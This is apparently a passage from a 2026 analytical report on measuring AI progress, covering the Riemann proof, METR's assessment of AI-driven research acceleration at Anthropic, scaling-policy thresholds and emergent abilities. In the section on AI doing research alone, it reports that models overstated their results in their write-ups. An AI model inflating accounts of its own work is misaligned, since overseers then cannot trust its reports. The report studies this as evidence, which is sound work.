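Yudkowsky considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis an alarming sign. He says that, over three decades, people had named it in advance as the obvious warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that can be tested, including developing better AI. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol, and thinks AI has overtaken people in arguably the most difficult mental activity. Williams instead considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics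 and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky is right that choosing the problem beforehand matters. A sceptic could say of earlier results that AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it. But naming a problem in advance doesn't settle what solving it would show. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine turns the solar system into computing hardware to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Bostrom used the story to warn about badly chosen goals, and it gives no reason to think that only a superintelligence could find the proof.

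Suppose someone who expects AI to become good at everything had given it a 10% chance of producing the proof this year, and someone who expects it to excel only at work that can be checked had given it 8%. The proof then favours the first view by only 1.25 to one. It is much stronger evidence against a third view, that AI can only recombine textbook methods.

Other results from the same year make that third view even harder to defend. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October it released a batch of results that included, by Williams's count, 706 significant ones. Together, these results show that AI is strong in many branches of mathematics.

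Even within number theory, AI has supplied a decisive idea for one great problem but, so far, none for another, which is whether the ranks of elliptic curves have a limit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that participants in the search for high-rank curves have covered about ten billion billion curves by one estimate, yet nobody, human or AI, seems to have an idea that would settle the question.

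### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal objected to using famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, published in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields. They argue, as reported in 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026), that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim of conceptual understanding. A solution to an important problem usually meant that someone had found a new insight or method, which other mathematicians then simplified until students could learn it. If companies optimise for the number of problems solved, solutions may stop being a sign of new understanding.

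The declaration is mainly about harm to mathematics, but the same argument applies to measurement. When a person proves a great theorem, we can safely assume they understand the proof and can explain it. That assumption failed for the Riemann proof. Maier wrote two days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, itself written with AI, had reached 265 pages by then. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and doesn't fully prove any of them.

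A written proof can also differ from the one a computer has checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. The theorem can be true even if the written proof doesn't correctly explain why.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages of human work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

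Nguyen's example shows that people can accept a theorem even if no one person understands the whole proof. But specialists understood each part of that classification when they wrote it, and in November nobody could say the same of the Riemann proof. Understanding should have its own milestone, which could be reached when mathematicians who had no part in the proof use its ideas to solve a different problem. This would take longer to judge than a check in Lean, but it would be closer to what mathematicians value.

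### Ladders of milestones

Some organisations arrange milestones in a sequence to show how much progress remains. OpenAI's five levels, which became public in July 2024, are conversation, human-level problem solving, agents that can take actions, AI that can aid invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) pointed out that neither AGI nor superintelligence appears on the list, so it is unclear which level would count as either.

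Systems also don't have to reach these levels in order, though a ladder implies that they do. AI had contributed new ideas to mathematics by late 2026, which is level 4. Yet none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work met its standard for employees, which suggests level 3 was incomplete. Level 5 doesn't require level 4 either, because many organisations, such as payroll companies, rarely invent anything. The levels are better read as five abilities, each of which a system can have to some degree.

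The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a sequence of milestones in which each should help to cause the next. An automated coder could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, and a superhuman AI researcher could replace its human researchers too. These systems would then speed up progress towards superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that beats the best people on virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin by which those people beat the typical professional.

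This order is more convincing because it has a mechanism behind it, though limited computing power or poor research judgement could still delay the later steps. The last step is hard to measure because "twice the margin" makes sense only on a scale with equal intervals, and nobody has established one for general capability. Its bar is also much lower than Genewein and colleagues', since it compares AI with individuals instead of large groups.

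The group has changed its dates considerably. *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, had a superhuman coder arriving in early 2027 and a superhuman researcher a few months later. The group later estimated that progress in 2025 was roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario on the measures it could quantify. By the end of 2025, its members had moved their estimates for automated coding to around 2030. In the 2026 update mentioned earlier, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues again expected that AI able to replace all of a company's researchers would arrive in 2027.

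The forecast moved back by about three years and then forward again within twenty months. These changes may be a reasonable response to new evidence, but they mean that the latest date should have wide error bars. The sequence is more useful for deciding what to watch for than for planning around a particular year.

### Revenue, jobs and growth

Economic milestones avoid many disputes about what a test measures, because somebody has paid for the result, but they can be poor measures of capability. According to press reports from late 2024, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check a profit, but a company could reach that figure by selling a fairly ordinary chatbot to enough people, and a far more capable system could fall short of it because of competition.

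Revenue can fall even while AI does more work. If prices fell by three quarters in a year, matching the fall in the computing cost of a fixed job, and customers bought three times as many jobs, revenue would drop by 25%.

Employment is also an indirect measure of AI capability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but demand for radiologists grew. Their job also includes talking to doctors, handling unusual cases and taking legal responsibility, and cheaper scans led to more scans. Counting lost jobs would have missed most of the progress in image recognition.

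Growth in the whole economy comes later still, partly because the remaining human work becomes a bottleneck. Suppose AI did half of all work instantly and at no cost, but every product still needed the other half in the same proportion as before. If the freed workers moved to that other half, output could at most double. Spread over ten years, that doubling would add about 7% a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but well short of the 20% in the table. Real economies can substitute one kind of work for another, so the limit isn't strict.

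Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Organisations also have to redesign jobs, train people, decide who is liable for mistakes and learn when to trust the results.

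Electricity is a well-known precedent. Around 1900, about twenty years after the first power stations, electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. At first, many owners just replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines, which took another two decades or more.

If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, ordinary growth figures for 2027 would be weak evidence against a large rise in capability, because both fast and slow technical progress would produce them. Their argument is most persuasive for hospitals, courts and old companies with many rules, and less so for the companies that build AI. Those companies can change how their staff work within weeks, already employ people who know how to use the models, and do much of their work in code and experiments that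 a computer can check.

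## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The speed of AI research matters for every other forecast of AI progress. Forecasters who extrapolate a time horizon or a capability index assume that the computing power and human effort behind AI progress will keep growing roughly as before. If AI takes over much of the research, each better model also speeds up work on the next one, and forecasters can no longer rely on the old trend.

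The most extreme form of this process is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Progress could speed up long before that, but whether it keeps speeding up depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each generation of models doubles the speed of research, but the next generation takes 1.5 times as much work because researchers have already found the easy improvements. Each generation then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If it took 2.5 times as much work, each would take 25% longer, even though the AI assistants kept improving. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether the feedback between better AI and faster research could be strong enough to sustain itself.

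### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI is "building itself" may have any of these in mind:

| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 90% in September 2026 | The company's count of code contributions |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% in August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Speed-up of researchers | Estimates from about 2.5 to 12 times | Economic models and staff reports |
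| Speed-up of capability | About 2 times since October 2025 | Mainly the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index |

Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, 2026). The share was in the low single digits before February 2025 and had passed 80% by May 2026. Engineers still direct and review the work.

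The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up research, because the rest of a researcher's job can become a bottleneck, just as human work can in the wider economy. The volume of code doesn't measure this either. The filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at over 45 times the 2024 level, up from the eight times Anthropic had reported for the second quarter. Nothing in the company's benchmark scores suggests that its research became more than five times faster between those quarters.

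The 26% figure comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development. It covers work that Claude led under human supervision, and it was under 1% in February. A lenient rater would make the figure too high, but the rise would still be real if the rater was equally lenient in both months.

### How much faster a researcher works

Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers first requires a definition of speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes one called serial labour acceleration. The speed-up is four if the company would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose all of it and have every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

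Surveys tend to measure how much longer people's current work would take without AI, which differs from how much AI speeds up research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and Redwood Research thought a fourfold serial acceleration very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI* explains that such answers come out high because people have already switched to work that AI is good at. The essay estimates that the usual survey question gives an answer of 3 to 20 when the true speed-up is around 1.6.

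One of Anthropic's own examples shows the problem. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But without AI, nobody would have spent that long on it, because the fixes, though useful, were probably not worth four years of an engineer's time.

METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In a METR experiment from early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

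Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, starts from the amount of code instead. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's speed-up is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the growth in code output and $\beta$ is the share of working time that coding took before AI. With eight times as much code and half the time spent coding, $U = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The answer could fall below 2 if AI writes long-winded code or if much of the new code is barely useful.

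The formula also assumes that extra code is a middling substitute for other work. For an eightfold increase in code, this assumption hardly matters, since Kwa gets a speedup of 2.75 if code is a poor substitute and 2.91 if it is a good one. But the two estimates are this close only for increases near eightfold. With the newer figure of 45, the same two assumptions give 3.7 and 12, so we can infer less from it about how fast researchers are working.

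### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast capability itself is improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

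METR found that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement about Anthropic's overall progress on well-specified tasks, and also draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish.

The AECI result depends heavily on the method of analysis, and reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no change in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos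 and a change of slope, and got a new slope 1.63 times the old one. The speedup is probably real, but "twice as fast" is a rounded figure from the middle of a wide range.

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, and other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Readers mostly have to trust METR on this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to check the 80% figure.

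There are some reasons to give METR the benefit of the doubt. It published the conflicts of interest it knew of, including that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming its own forecast. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

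### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
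2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, thinks the company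 has already met it.

No available measurement can distinguish a speedup of 1.9 from one of 2.1, so the dispute is about which side should prevail when the measurement is inconclusive. If the threshold is meant to trigger precautions in time, it makes more sense to act when the uncertainty interval includes two than to wait until the central estimate passes it.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

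Doubling the rate of progress would take much more than doubling researchers' speed, because their work is only part of what goes into a better model. Cotra uses three steps to estimate how much more.

The first step separates software from hardware. Cotra treats capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose training compute and software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If software had contributed two thirds of the old progress, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra widens the estimate to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole speedup.

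In the second step, software progress itself has two inputs, the labour of researchers and the computing power for their experiments:

$$\text{software progress} = (\text{labour})^{a} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{1-a}$$

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, $a$ is 0.5. With experiment compute unchanged, the labour needed then grows with the square of the speedup, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

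Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and growth in computing power were enough to offset this only at the old pace. Suppose, for illustration, that each year's worth of progress at the old pace raises the labour needed for further progress by 50%. A year at 2.5 times the old pace adds 1.5 extra years' worth, so AI has to supply another factor of $1.5^{1.5} \approx 1.8$. An uplift that started at six would then have to reach about 11. Cotra's own rough figure is 10, meaning that researchers do ten days' work in a day. This is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because a large team has to coordinate.

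### Testing the premises

The split between hardware and software changes fairly little when different growth estimates are used. The rates from Genewein and colleagues given earlier (each year, training compute grows by a factor of 3.75 and algorithms become three times as efficient) give a software factor of 3.2. Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms cut the necessary compute sixfold a year gives 2.7.

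Treating a doubled AECI slope as doubled growth in effective compute is harder to defend, because nobody has shown that AECI points are equal steps. The result also depends heavily on the size of the overall speedup, because the second step squares the software speedup. If hardware and software used to contribute equally, the low end of METR's range (1.3) requires 2.6 times the labour and the high end (3) requires 25 times. METR's figure of 1.4, from all developers' models, requires only 3.2 times.

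The answer is also very sensitive to how much experiments matter. The table shows the necessary increase in labour if experiment compute follows its old trend:

| Weight of labour ($a$) | Software twice as fast | Software three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (labour matters more) | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (equal) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.3 (experiments matter more) | 10 | 39 |

If experiments matter much more than labour, AI would have to make researchers 10 to 39 times faster to cause the whole acceleration, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. A 39-fold speedup is hard to believe, so someone who thinks experiments dominate should doubt that faster researchers were the only cause. With $a$ at 0.3, making researchers ten times faster doubles the pace of software progress and makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

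Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say they now get about 12 times as much done. This is weak evidence for the tenfold figure, because people have greatly overestimated their uplift in such reports before. If staff are overestimating by a factor of three, as they easily could be, the actual uplift is about four.

### Who bought the experiments

All of those figures assume that Anthropic didn't increase experiment compute faster than before. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks it would have increased compute faster. If AI lets researchers produce three times as many ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy three times as many experiments to test them.

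If labour and experiment compute both rise by the same factor, software progress speeds up by that factor too, whatever the value of $a$. Researchers then need to be only two to three times as productive to make software progress two to three times as fast, at least at the start. With $a$ at 0.55, the value Tadepalli uses, 55% of the credit goes to AI's labour and 45% to computing power. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI.

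METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its final training runs any faster. However, Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, not its accounts. Chips are scarce, and a chip used for experiments can't also serve customers or train the next model, so Anthropic may have bought much less than the ideal amount.

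Part of the disagreement is also about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made them worth running, then there would have been no acceleration without AI, and METR could reasonably attribute the acceleration to AI. The distinction matters to regulators because Tadepalli's account implies that limiting computing power for research would slow progress considerably, even if companies kept their AI assistants. The distinction also matters for Anthropic's threshold, whose second condition excludes acceleration due to computing power.

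### AI left to do the research alone

Results from direct tests are much less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method, which should have made the task much easier.

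In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and AI does far better on some other research tasks. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers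 closed 23% in about a week.

Anthropic's agents had a much easier human baseline to beat than Epoch AI's models did, so that result is less inconsistent with Epoch AI's 15% and 2% than it looks. The agents spent 800 hours in total and were compared with two researchers who spent a week, whereas Epoch AI compared its models with a finished method that people considered worth publishing. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

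### How both kinds of evidence can be true

The direct tests measure what AI can do without people, whereas METR measured the progress of a company where people and AI work together. A researcher at Anthropic can drop a bad idea after an hour, ignore an inflated write-up, and tell ten agents to try something else. In Epoch AI's test, nobody did that for the model. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

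Most progress doesn't require inventing a new method. Anthropic describes the usual routine as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and AI is good at most of those steps. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

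The tests cast some doubt on the largest estimates. Suppose AI makes part of a researcher's job instantaneous and leaves the rest as slow as before. To be ten times faster overall, the researcher must have spent 90% of the old working day on the part AI now does. That is possible for someone who mostly wrote and debugged code, but hard to believe for a whole research staff whose AI still chooses poor directions and exaggerates its findings. A threefold speed-up requires AI to take over only two thirds of the day. The evidence as a whole best fits researchers who are perhaps three to five times as fast and have much more computing power for experiments. That would still be enough for something like METR's doubling.

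The forecast also depends on whether people are still needed to choose research directions. If they are, their judgement becomes the bottleneck as the rest of the work gets faster, and the acceleration levels off unless AI learns to choose directions too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

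### Data that would settle it

The obvious experiment is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare how long they take. METR has run trials like this, but they are becoming less reliable. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the results understate the speed-up. Developers who run several agents at once also can't tell how long each task took.

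A company could get around the refusals by giving each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. Nobody would have to give up AI, and the comparison would show how much the newest model adds. Adding up the gains from several models would give a reasonable estimate of the total effect of AI since 2024, which a single comparison wouldn't show.

The most useful single disclosure would be Anthropic's quarterly computing power for experiments. If it stayed on its old trend, Tadepalli is wrong and AI must have sped up researchers enormously. If it grew two or three times faster than that, a modest speed-up is enough. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway.

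Comparable figures from other companies would help too. In a November follow-up, OpenAI reports on inputs such as agent use, on research activity, and on outputs, including its own version of the ECI. AI is the likely cause if companies with equally good AI assistants all speed up by similar amounts. If only Anthropic speeds up, the cause is more likely to be specific to Anthropic, such as better hiring, which two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned as a major factor. Repeating Epoch AI's test on each new model, using a human method published after that model's training ended, would show whether the 15% is rising.

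Even without any of this, the next year of AECI scores will be informative. The index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If it continues at that pace through 2027, AI will have sped up research without setting off a feedback loop. A rise of 45 points would be much harder to explain without one. However, the benchmarks behind the index would have to be able to measure such a rise, and METR says they are increasingly saturated.

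## Telling a jump in capability from a steady trend

When people say that AI has jumped, they may mean that capability rose once and then kept improving at the old rate, that the rate of improvement changed, or that models can now do something they couldn't do before. A change in the rate alters every later forecast, whereas a single rise has a one-time effect.

### Steps, changes of speed and new abilities

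Suppose the best models have been gaining 14 points a year on a capability index, and a new one scores six points above that trend. The table shows how far above the old trend later record-setting models should score under three explanations for the higher score.

| Explanation | At release | 3 months later | 6 months later | 1 year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, or a gain that came early | 6 | Falling towards 0 | About 0 | 0 |
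| A step | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A step, then doubled speed | 6 | 9.5 | 13 | 20 |

Nobody can tell the two explanations apart on release day, and three months may not be enough either. Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for the next record-setting model on its index, and in November 2026 that range was from 3.5 points below the trend to 6 points above it. With that much scatter, one model's score isn't enough to reliably distinguish 6 points from 9.5 at three months, but after a year the two explanations differ by 14 points.

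Reasoning models brought both a jump in capability and faster progress. In September 2024, when OpenAI released the first ones, Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models started at 137.3, while its trend for other models stood at 132.6. The 4.7-point jump equaled about nine months of progress at the old pace. By late February 2025 the gap had widened to 8.3 points, as expected if reasoning models were also improving faster. The comparison ends there because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model.

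A jump in one ability may barely move a general index, so it is easiest to recognise against a forecast for that ability alone. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that the horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is wide, from eight minutes to an hour, because Astra had nearly saturated the tests, but even eight minutes is ahead of the forecast for 2028.

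### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues argued that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they get bigger. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). Models score no better than chance on a test of such an ability until they reach a certain size, and then score much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. If such jumps were common, it would be very hard to forecast what the next model could do.

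Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right with the same probability, and its mistakes are independent. If the answer counts only when every part is right, the score is that probability to the power of ten:

| Accuracy on each part | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
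| Whole answers right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only when all ten parts of an answer are correct, the score barely changes as accuracy on each part rises from 50% to 70%, then climbs from 11% to 90% as accuracy rises from 80% to 99%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model's underlying score rises smoothly with size but the test reports only whether it exceeds a pass mark, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1.

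When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, most of the jumps became smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) says they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

But sometimes the all-or-nothing measure is the one that matters. A ten-step proof with one wrong step is invalid. If a system gets each step right 80% of the time, about nine in ten of its ten-step answers contain a mistake, so someone has to check all of them carefully. At 99%, only about one in ten does, and many users would start to rely on the system. For them, the change is as abrupt as the jump in the score.

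Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is compatible with this, because it concerns what happened inside the model and whether anyone could have predicted it. A tester who had tracked accuracy on the separate parts of each answer could have predicted the rise in fully correct answers. It therefore makes sense to report the continuous measure for forecasting and the strict one for deciding what the system is fit to do.

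### Sudden changes that better scoring doesn't remove

Later research is mixed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size and found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a threshold, even when performance is measured on a continuous scale. The same paper describes a sceptical result from Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

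Some of the clearest sudden changes are in very small models, which researchers can train many times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size, each from a different random starting point. Loss fell smoothly, but certain abilities appeared abruptly and unpredictably, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to. The paper builds on work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on the random starting point. Larger models succeed more often.

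This matters for frontier models because developers can't afford to train each one ten times. Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next. The average rises fairly gently, but a developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing complete failure followed by complete success.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows that a sudden change can still be predictable. In 30 small models with identical settings, a component that looks back at the previous word formed before the model learned to continue repeated patterns. When the component formed predicted when the ability appeared (rank correlation 0.977), with a median warning of about 15% of the training run. Howe then built an artificial language in which the component was useful for another reason, and the method gave a false warning in all ten runs where the ability could not develop.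 A stricter rule prevented these false warnings. However, the method needs a known precursor, and nobody has identified one for an ability such as choosing good research questions.

Individual skills can appear suddenly, at least in small models, although the scoring method explains many of the published cases. This is weak evidence for sudden jumps in general capability, because an index combines many skills and its total can still rise smoothly if they appear at different times.

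### Fitting curves to the frontier

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures to find out whether growth in general capability had sped up. Three were a single straight line, a line with a break wherever it fits best, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The other five bend upwards, and one of them becomes infinite at a finite date.

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data, so Epoch AI tested the curves on later data. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and measured its error on those released in the next six months. Then it added another model and repeated the test.

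Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines did best overall on these, and the line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the exception, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

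The study is good evidence that progress on the three measures sped up, but much weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The two-line version also has an advantage over the others because it relies on someone labeling which models are reasoning models. Nobody could have fitted the second line in summer 2024, before any reasoning models existed. The "reasoning model" label also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

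Epoch AI had earlier put the acceleration at 90% for the ECI, starting in April 2024, and at 40% for time horizons, starting in October 2024. The April date is five months before the first reasoning models came out, and the fitting method is a simpler explanation for this gap than a separate cause. A fit made of two joined lines can change slope but can't show a sudden jump. If the real change was a jump in September, the fitted line has to bend earlier to reach the higher scores, so the date of a fitted break is a poor guide to its cause. Epoch AI's two separate trends, for example, cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards.

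Searching for the best date also makes breaks easier to find by chance, so a break found this way needs stronger evidence than one at a date fixed beforehand. *TasteVal* tried every release date with at least three models on each side and found that its measure of research taste began to rise faster in December 2025. The break remained when the paper plotted the measure against the ECI instead of time. This suggests that models were improving at designing experiments faster than their general scores would imply, and that more frequent releases don't fully explain the break.

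The choice of curve can determine the forecast. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) explained the recent acceleration with two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, and predicted that the reasoning curve would soon start to flatten. An S-curve always flattens, so the model has a plateau built in unless there is another breakthrough, as the paper acknowledges. METR's November results, nine months later, showed no plateau.

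### How long a real acceleration takes to show

Ho and colleagues used simulated data with a known acceleration to test how quickly their index would reveal it. A typical simulation had 600 models released over ten years and 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Capability rose at a constant rate until 2027 and then at a faster one, with random noise added. They fitted a line with one break to the frontier models and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope rose by enough.

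The earlier estimate of two to three months to detect a doubling assumes moderate noise and an acceleration in every model. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time.

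The false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At the average rate, even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of a doubling by only 2.6. For example, it would raise an estimated 20% chance to about 40%.

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on real data. It found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Their threshold was a factor of two, so the method would not have flagged the best-documented acceleration so far.

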